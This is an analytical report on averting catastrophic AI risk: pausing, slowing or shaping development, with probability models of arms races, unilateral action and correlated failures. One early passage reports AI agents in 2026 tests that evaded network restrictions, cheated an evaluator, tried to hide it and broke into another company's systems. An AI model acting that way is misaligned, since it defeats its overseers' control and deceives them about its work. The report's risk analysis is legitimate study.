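# Whether AI risk can be averted, and what weaker incentives to build AI could achieve

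## What averting AI risk could mean

Averting AI risk means keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, or at least making one less likely. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of many millions of deaths, or the lasting loss of human control, whether AI systems or the people using them cause it. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies and state projects able to build systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Several of them are working towards superintelligence, AI that would outperform the best human experts at virtually every task. The simplest way to avoid the dangers of superintelligence is not to build it. Most other proposals assume that someone will build it, and try to change who does so, when and how.

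### The harms, and how likely they are

Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, lists three risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped write, groups the risks in much the same way.

Loss of control, the least familiar of these, covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The danger is greatest when a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its builders did not intend. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions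 during tests inside OpenAI, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). People stopped the agents, so the episode does not meet the definition, but a scientific panel with a UN mandate concluded that stopping them gave no assurance about more capable agents.

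Misuse can cause harm without misalignment. A model that does exactly what its user asks could help that user make a biological weapon, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices do this. The remaining harm comes from a hurried transition, in which people lose their jobs faster than they find new ones and governments have too little time to write rules. Most of this harm would be far smaller than a catastrophe, but it is relevant here because a faster transition makes it worse even when every system works as its builders intended.

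Estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are vary widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean above the median. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers clustered around 10%, but he thinks they probably reflect what humans have written, so they add little evidence.

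Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, and Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). These figures measure different things, since Hubinger's covers only the next decade and Amodei's includes outcomes well short of extinction. Catastrophe, as used here, includes extinction but also outcomes that most of humanity survives, so its probability must be at least as high as that of extinction.

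Some critics think the figures mean very little. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support them, and there is indeed no record of past superintelligences from which to count failures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the researcher survey. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of its questions were written from an existential-risk point of view, and that some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. The question behind the 5% median does not include that assumption, which weakens the objection somewhat, but the median still leaves out researchers who decline for Dietterich's reasons.

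### Preventing, slowing and shaping

Prevention means that nobody builds a certain kind of AI, either ever or until stated conditions hold. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, regards it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Still, the prohibition would be permanent if the two conditions were never met.

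Slowing AI development lets capabilities grow, but later or more slowly than developers could manage. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group does not think people can hold it off for good, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). It wants the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify, so that the final stretch of development takes perhaps a decade instead of one year.

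Shaping means changing who builds AI, what kind they build or what precautions they take, without trying to delay it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, for instance, that a named person should be accountable for every consequential decision about a frontier system, and that developers should publish how long they spend building a system and how long they spend checking it. They write that nothing in their paper "asks anyone to slow down".

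The categories overlap. Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who get the access of an employee and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. On their own, these evaluators are a form of shaping, but in his plan they also provide the verification that a later slowdown would depend on. Usage also varies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) uses "slowing" both for shifting effort into less risky research and for halting whole categories of work until researchers are confident that the work is safe. In this report's terms, the first is shaping and the second is prevention.

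The best-known proposal, the pause letter of March 2023, falls near the border between delay and prevention. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter leans towards prevention in holding that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive, but its actual demand was for a delay of some months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that it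 sought no ban on AI research as a whole or on systems already on the market.

The letter collected 31,810 signatures, and the later statement on superintelligence collected 134,015. The six months went by without a pause. Amodei now wants to slow down too, but he maintains that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time.

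Lasting prevention would eliminate the danger from the kind of AI it covered. Slowing and shaping would only make a catastrophe less likely or delay it. The same is true of weakening the incentive to build, which is what a developer expects to gain from a system minus the expenses and harm it expects from building it. A developer with less to gain may build later, more carefully, or not at all, but it is still free to go ahead.

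When the stakes are this large, even a reduction in risk too small for anyone to ever observe can be worth a lot. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%, saves more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population.

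Delay should be counted separately from a reduction in the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is exactly as likely in 2040 as it would have been in 2030, the delay gives people ten more years of life without it, but also ten years without whatever good the technology would have done. If researchers use the time to make the systems safer, the probability falls too. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all, and she considers this a bad mental habit.

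### What "many AI systems" can mean

Many of the arguments about restraint depend on how many AI systems there are, which can be counted in several ways. In November 2026, Kauk downloaded the catalogue of OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many companies, for his study. It held 344 models after he removed duplicates, and the 241 he analysed came from 33 developers. "Many systems" can mean many developers. It can also mean many successive models, since each developer goes on to train another. The 33 developers offered about seven models each, though some were only different sizes of the same generation. The phrase can also mean many kinds of system, such as the models for coding, role-play, image generation, translation and music that Kauk excluded. Or it can mean many running copies of a single model, like the group of agents in the OpenAI tests, which Amodei calls a swarm.

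Developers and successive models matter most to the question of restraint, because a treaty, a law or a weaker incentive could reduce their number. One fewer company might work at the frontier, or developers might skip a generation of models. Most of the 33 developers are far from the frontier, so the number relevant to restraint is much smaller. Copies of one model share the same trained parameters, so a thousand of them can all have the same flaw.

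One rule of probability is enough to show how risk can grow with numbers. Suppose that each of *n* independent events has the chance *p* of happening. Any one of them fails to happen with the chance 1 − *p*. Since the events do not influence one another, the chance that none of them happens is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. In all other cases at least one happens, and the chance of that is

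1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For example, the chance *p* of rolling a six with an ordinary die is 1/6, or 16.7%. The chance of at least one six in four rolls is 1 − (5/6)^4, or 51.8%, and in ten rolls it is 83.8%. Adding 1/6 four times would give 66.7%, which is too high because it counts runs with several sixes more than once.

Rolling fewer times or making a six less likely on each roll would lower that last number. Five rolls instead of ten give 59.8%. Ten rolls of a twelve-sided die, on which a six comes up half as often, give 58.1%. Halving the number of attempts therefore lowers the probability about as much as halving the danger of each attempt.

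All this assumes that AI systems fail independently. If ten electronic dice take their result from one random number generator, they always show the same face, so the chance of seeing a six is 1/6, as it would be with a thousand such dice. Similarly, if all AI systems of a kind shared a flaw, they would fail together or not at all, and the chance of a failure would not depend on how many there were. This is called common-cause risk. What building fewer systems could achieve depends heavily on how much of the danger from AI is of this type.

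### From the margins to governments

When Grace published her essay in December 2022, her impression was that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. The pause letter brought the idea to a wide public three months later, and when its six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) presented signatories' views on what should come next. In 2026 the idea gained support within AI companies. At that year's World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support work on the tools for a deliberate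 slowdown, and Amodei's essay followed in September. The US and Chinese governments were less receptive. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports. On 26 September, Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November.

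American opinion leans towards caution. In an October poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A person can consistently oppose developing superintelligence for now without wanting to stop all AI development, because superintelligence is only one kind of AI.

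The main positions fall roughly into five camps. Some people would keep going, including the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Sceptics such as Shendruk think that talk of extinction distracts from what is really going on. Others, including Rosenbacke and colleagues, would shape AI without changing its speed, and want somebody to be able to say no. A fourth camp, which includes Amodei and the AI Futures Project, would slow AI down so that capabilities grow no faster than the work of making them safe. The fifth would stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that avoiding extinction requires every relevant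 company and government to halt the race together.

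## Whether advanced AI can be prevented at all

People who want to stop AI often hear that somebody will build it anyway. Grace connects this answer with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" of 2014. As long as research does not effectively cease, Bostrom wrote, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture leaves open whether research could cease. The claim that AI is inevitable closes that gap with four premises:

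- Advanced AI is possible, and valuable enough that people will want to build it.
- Many actors, meaning companies or states, can build it or soon will be able to.
- Nobody can watch them all.
- Delay only moves the date.

Anyone who accepts all four premises must expect a prohibition to fail eventually. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist at UMass Boston calls such arguments a new version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops the same way whatever people choose. The arguments may be deterministic, but their premises could still be true of AI in particular.

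### Whether people build everything valuable

Prevention is only a question if superintelligence is possible, so the dispute is about its value to whoever builds it. Grace points out that nobody bothers to make a machine that would only hurt its owner, and she thinks an AI that would probably kill its makers belongs in the same category. She accepts that the makers may not believe it would kill them, or may care more about success now than about a disaster later, but she doubts that even large gains make a technology unavoidable. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

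AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, has looked for more concrete evidence. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. The group has investigated three of these cases.

One is geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that releasing reflective particles into the stratosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year, with worldwide benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The idea dates from 1974, but large countries have not acted on it because too little research exists to show that the risks are small. Research is scarce because most climate scientists oppose it, which makes funding hard to get, and because environmental groups campaign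 against particular experiments. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. The restraint may now be ending. Chalmin's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (2026), written for a group that campaigns against the technology, reports that research funding is increasing massively.

Some countries have held back from nuclear power while others have not. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates this restraint to 1964 in the United States, when a planned plant at Bodega Bay was abandoned, to a 1987 referendum in Italy, and to Germany's 2011 decision to close its plants. The group estimates that restraint costs these countries billions of dollars and causes thousands of deaths a year. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. Then regulation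 and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers got less practice and nuclear power stayed expensive, which reinforced the restraint.

The third case is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Since 1974, review boards in the United States have had to weigh the ethics of such studies. People blame a board for approving a trial that goes wrong, but rarely for rejecting a useful one. During the covid pandemic, nobody ran a challenge trial of a vaccine until several vaccines had passed conventional tests. Earlier trials might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner, and AI Impacts estimates the loss at trillions of dollars and at least 100,000 lives.

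People do forgo technologies worth enormous sums. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially those backed by enforceable rules. The main uncertainty about its three cases is whether anyone in a position to act could have captured the value. Pfizer would not obviously have earned more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. AI developers, by contrast, can charge for what they build, and Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI when AI Impacts was writing. AI also has a large research community with careers at stake, which geoengineering lacked when the taboo against it formed.

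For prevention, the most important difference between nuclear power and AI is how the danger grows. To someone worried about nuclear waste, two plants are about twice as bad as one, so Italy's ban achieved something even though France kept building. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a ban that worked as well as Italy's would not be enough.

### How many actors have to hold back

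Suppose ten actors could build a prohibited system and each has a 10% chance per year of doing so anyway. By the rule used earlier for dice, the chance that at least one builds it in a given year is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. With two actors, it is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%.

Restraint also has to last. Over ten years, two actors have twenty opportunities between them to break it, and the chance that at least one of them does rises to 88%. To keep that chance to 10%, each actor's chance of breaking restraint would have to be only about 0.5% a year, or about 0.1% if there were ten actors.

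Even an actor who is neither selfish nor reckless may go ahead with a project that others hold back from. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can launch a project alone. Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value of −1. Each member's estimate of the value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A member goes ahead if the estimate is positive, which requires an error above +1 and has a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. The unilateralist's curse is that the most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group.

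Bostrom and colleagues recommend that members of such a group be more reluctant to act alone the larger the group is. If a project is as likely to be good as bad, and estimates have the same errors as before, a member of a pair should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only on one above 1. The curse also works in reverse. If every state must ratify a treaty, the state with the lowest opinion of it can block it. If every state had to consent before a ban on AI could end, the most fearful state could keep the ban in place forever.

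*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the recommendation, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. People who ignored the consensus have done a lot of good. But most of that good came from projects whose failure others could survive and correct, and the curse is worse when a mistake is irreversible.

The model also bears on a disagreement about why developers race. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, blames a coordination problem in which everyone might prefer caution but nobody wants to hold back alone. (Sharpe uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches the smartest humans at almost everything.) Matthew Barnett objected in a comment that extinction would kill the builders too, so no developer can take the gains and leave that loss to others. He thinks developers race because they disagree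 about how large the risks and benefits are. If he is right, better evidence could achieve much of what a treaty would, but until that evidence arrives, the developer with the lowest estimate of the risk will go first.

The calculations assume that actors decide independently, which is not quite true. Actors read the same research, and a frightening accident might make all of them more careful at once, which would help a ban hold. Imitation does not help in this way, because the ban has already failed by the time others copy the first actor to break it.

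Prevention therefore depends heavily on keeping the number of capable actors small. For now, compute limits that number, because training a frontier system takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which few companies or states can afford. But as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods, more actors can afford to reach any given capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes, expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

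A ban on large training runs alone would get harder to keep every year as more actors became able to break it. Suppose two actors are able to build advanced AI today, the number doubles every two years, and each has a 1% chance a year of breaking the ban. The chance that someone breaks it within ten years is then 71%, compared with 18% if the number stayed at two. This is why Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a global ban to cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms as well as advanced AI.

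### Watching the builders, and gaining time

A company building a nuclear plant in the United States can be detected early, but AI Impacts observes that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. States can also hide their work, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons research.

However, nobody needs to watch every programmer if dangerous systems require large, traceable facilities. The researcher Carl Shulman, in a comment on Sharpe, argues that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies from negligently building AI that would overthrow them, if they took the danger seriously. The two governments would then have to check on each other, which is hard but much easier than watching the whole world. It would stay easier only while few other countries could build such systems.

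Some restraint works with little surveillance. Cloning or genetically modifying people might make a country more competitive, yet Grace finds that countries barely pursue either, even without an explicit agreement. Someone in China did edit babies' genes, and went to prison for it. The norm survived this breach because the effects were local, but a norm against superintelligence might not survive a single breach.

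The argument that delay is futile because it only postpones the danger has the same weakness as the argument that medicine is futile because everyone dies. Yudkowsky holds that if all the powerful actors refrained together, they would only postpone the danger, unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. Grace replies that even one extra year gives eight billion people more time to improve things. Relations between countries may change, and so may public opinion, as it did within weeks in February 2020. She also doubts that delay is limited to a year or two, since regulation and public distaste have held back other technologies for much longer.

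A conditional prohibition has to last only until developers can show that a system is safe. How long that would take depends on whether the added time makes AI safer. The harder problem for prevention is that nobody knows in advance how long the prohibition must last, and the number of actors able to build advanced AI may keep growing in the meantime.

### Grace's replies to the objections

Grace lists ten objections to slowing AI down, three of them from the blogger Scott Alexander. The one she examines most closely is that whoever slows down will lose an arms race to someone less careful. In her basic model of an arms race, each of two players either builds or passes. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. With AI, there is also a chance that building destroys everything, and then both players lose 10. If neither builds, both get 0. Otherwise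 a player can expect these results:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Builds alone | Both build | Passes while the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

With these payoffs, a player should build if the risk of destruction is below 45% and not build if it is above 90%, whatever the other player does. Between those thresholds, the best choice is to copy the other player, so mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race.

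Grace uses made-up numbers to show that a dangerous technology need not produce an arms race. But most of the extinction estimates given earlier are far below 45%, so a player who believed them and accepted these payoffs would build. The conclusion changes if destruction is much worse than losing the race. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower boundary would fall to about 8%. The upper boundary would stay at 90%, because once the other player builds, passing no longer removes the danger. In this model, fear of catastrophe therefore helps sustain mutual restraint but does little to start it.

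Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of each player's safety work benefits the other. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the opponent spends all its effort on speed. The best strategy is still to put everything into safety. The opponent builds advanced AI first, but its system is halfway to being fully safe because it benefits from the other player's safety work. Grace doubts that either model is very good, and says the results are sensitive to the assumptions.

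She answers the objection that nobody could coordinate the whole world by arguing that coordination often needs no central agreement. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone would benefit, and people who like Victorian clothes don't wear them in the street because social norms discourage it. If AI is a bad bet for whoever builds it, spreading good information might be enough. She also doesn't think persuasion is hopeless, and guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring a decent slowdown. Events since then have been discouraging, as the companies whose heads publicly supported a slower pace in 2026 kept building.

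Others worried that campaigning for a slowdown would betray AI researchers who are friendly to safety work. Grace answers that many of those researchers share the fear, and that people outside the safety community could do the campaigning. She thinks ignorant regulators would be good enough, since holding an activity back takes much less understanding than making it go well. Her argument is plausible for a general slowdown, but not for a selective ban, which has to separate dangerous systems from useful ones. She finds it hard to understand why people fear that a halt would never end. She thinks faster progress could turn out to be either safer, for instance because it comes in smaller steps, or less safe.

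Grace leans towards slowing AI down, but mainly wants people to think about it before they dismiss it. In a comment on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), a forum post sharing her essay, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage objected that the essay treats very different things as one. He would define slowing as reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and by that standard much of the essay defends AI policy in general. He added that restraint is a matter of degree, and that at the time companies could release systems more safely without giving up much. Later reviewers thought the essay had made slowing AI a much more common goal. One feared, however, that the arguments that win support, about jobs, copyright or disinformation, would also count against much other technology.

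### What people would give up

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building it is unlike playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

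His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. A launch then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

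Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die who would otherwise have benefited. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk at the start and *r* the rate at which research reduces it, while *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, and the launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is 3.9 years and the final risk is 3%. If research removes only 1% a year, waiting isn't worth it. Bostrom's later versions add factors such as discounting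 the future and testing systems before release, but long delays are still rarely the best choice.

These results depend on Bostrom's choice to count only people alive now. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be best when future generations also count. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends counting only living people as one component of a more plausible, more complex ethics. Even for people alive now, life expectancy is a strange guide. Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Maximizing average life expectancy would then make it right to launch a system certain to kill 96% of people if the other 4% then lived 1,400 years, which very few people would accept.

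A ban on superintelligence would also allow some medical uses of AI. Grace thinks narrower systems could do a lot for medicine and longevity, and Sharpe favours Anthony Aguirre's proposal to avoid only systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Bostrom agrees that such medical progress would affect how long to wait for superintelligence. He writes that a 50-year wait might make sense if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years.

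Bostrom's argument is strongest against a permanent ban, which few people propose. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually. He worries that a temporary ban could become permanent, or that algorithms and hardware could keep improving until dangerous systems run on consumer machines and nobody can govern them.

### Whether a halt is feasible

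Yudkowsky and Soares consider a halt necessary because they think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. At that level of risk, the benefits lost by halting hardly matter, since people would not live to enjoy them. Even in Bostrom's model, never launching superintelligence is best if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it.

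Those who think a halt is feasible argue that few actors are developing frontier AI and that every government has an interest in not losing power to a machine. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are possible.

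In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports a slowdown but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. With a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI, he thinks that how they build it matters enormously and that good choices can make the risks very small.

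Only the point about authoritarian states is relevant to whether a halt is feasible, and it assumes that no agreement could restrain them. Yet Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety. If the two countries could verify a slowdown, they could probably verify a halt by similar means. He could fairly reply that each country would give up far more in a halt and have a stronger motive to cheat.

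His other two reasons depend on how dangerous AI is, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The philosopher William MacAskill, responding to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that it would be extremely valuable to have the option to slow AI down in the future. Sharpe, who thought in 2025 that a pause was not yet feasible or quite warranted, would prepare that option by getting broad agreement now on which warning signs should trigger a global pause. Outsiders could also use such a list to check whether a company was keeping a promise to stop.

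## How the number of systems built changes the risk

Even if nobody can stop advanced AI altogether, a treaty, a tax or weaker demand might lead developers to build fewer dangerous systems. If systems fail independently, each one adds another chance of catastrophe, so building fewer reduces the risk. Building fewer would not reduce the risk if all the systems shared the same flaw, and would barely reduce it if whoever built superintelligence first settled the outcome for everyone.

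### Three ways for risks to combine

Suppose each system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, regardless of what happens with the others. By the rule used earlier for dice, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19% with two systems, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The 10% is only an illustration. The survey answers in Kauk's paper cover all future AI taken together, so we can't work out a risk per system from them.

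Each additional system adds less risk than the one before, because it changes the outcome only if none of the others causes a catastrophe. If each system has a 10% chance of causing one, the second adds 9 percentage points to the total risk and the tenth adds 3.9. If the chance is 0.1% each, ten systems give a total risk of almost exactly 1%, and removing one cuts that by about a tenth. At 50% each, the total is 99.9%, and removing one system barely reduces it. Building slightly fewer systems therefore reduces the total risk by the largest proportion when each system is fairly safe.

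However, developers use similar methods, so a 10% estimate may reflect uncertainty about whether those methods work. Perhaps there is a 10% chance that today's way of training AI always produces misaligned systems once they are capable enough, and a 90% chance that it never does. The risk is then common-cause, like that of the electronic dice, and stays at 10% unless no systems are built.

The truth could easily lie in between. Let *c* be the chance of a shared flaw and *p* the chance that a system fails for reasons of its own, such as a careless test. The total risk from *n* systems is then

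1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *c* is 5% and *p* is 5.3%, a single system again has a 10% risk. Ten systems have a 45% risk, compared with 65% if their failures were independent.

A commenter replying to the AI researcher David Krueger described a case in which the first system decides everything. Each developer has an 80% chance of reaching a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned it by then. All are equally likely to get there first. If the first system is aligned, it prevents misaligned ones from arising later, and if it is misaligned, everyone dies. With *n* developers, the chance of doom is

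0.9 × (1 − 0.2^*n*)

One developer gives 72%, two give 86.4% and three give 89.28%. The total can never exceed 90%, however many developers join.

| Number of systems or developers | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared | First system decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 72% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% | 89% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% | 90% |
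| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% | 90% |

Reducing the number of builders from three to two lowers the risk by 8 of 27 percentage points if failures are independent, by 3 of 89 if the first system determines the outcome, and not at all if the risk is entirely shared.

Removing one developer has little effect in the commenter's example because each has an 80% chance of success, so another will probably succeed anyway. If each had only a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence, the chance of doom would be 9% with one developer, 17% with two and 24% with three, so removing one of three would cut the risk by almost a third. Reducing the number of developers therefore lowers the risk more while success is still uncertain.

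### How much of the danger is shared

Nobody can measure how strongly catastrophic failures would be correlated, but researchers have measured the correlation between ordinary mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, on 568 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known. The correlation between each pair's errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall together. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and a common architecture. Some of the correlation would arise anyway, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

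Programming tests offer similar evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to twelve models. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Taking a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. Another study cited in the paper found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. If this continues, the shared part of the risk would grow.

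*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that how much correlation researchers find between models depends on their baseline. Two models that each get half the questions right should agree on half of them if their successes are unrelated. But if half the questions are easy and half are hard, both models may get all the easy ones right and all the hard ones wrong. They then agree on every question without sharing any unusual flaw.

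This is a good reason not to attribute all agreement to similar training. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, because if aligning superintelligence is currently too hard for anyone, developers with quite different methods could all fail for that reason.

Misuse is probably less of a shared risk than misalignment. Safeguards differ between companies, and someone who wants help with a weapon can look for the model with the weakest ones. Each additional developer of a sufficiently capable model gives that person another opportunity, even if all the models are equally well aligned.

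### Judging each developer by its marginal risk

A developer's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what others have already created. OpenAI applied this idea in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, reserving the right to relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable ones. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI had to announce it publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

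Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also moved away from judging the company's models in isolation. The old policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not implement the required safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit Anthropic to doing the latter alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up less safe.

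Krueger thinks appealing to marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what others already pose, is an excuse for building dangerous AI. He imagines a laboratory so careless with viruses that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding a second laboratory that is just as careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. He is right in this case, because the second laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first. One has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21% chance. A developer's marginal risk is much smaller than the risk it would pose alone only if the others are already very dangerous or the risk is largely shared.

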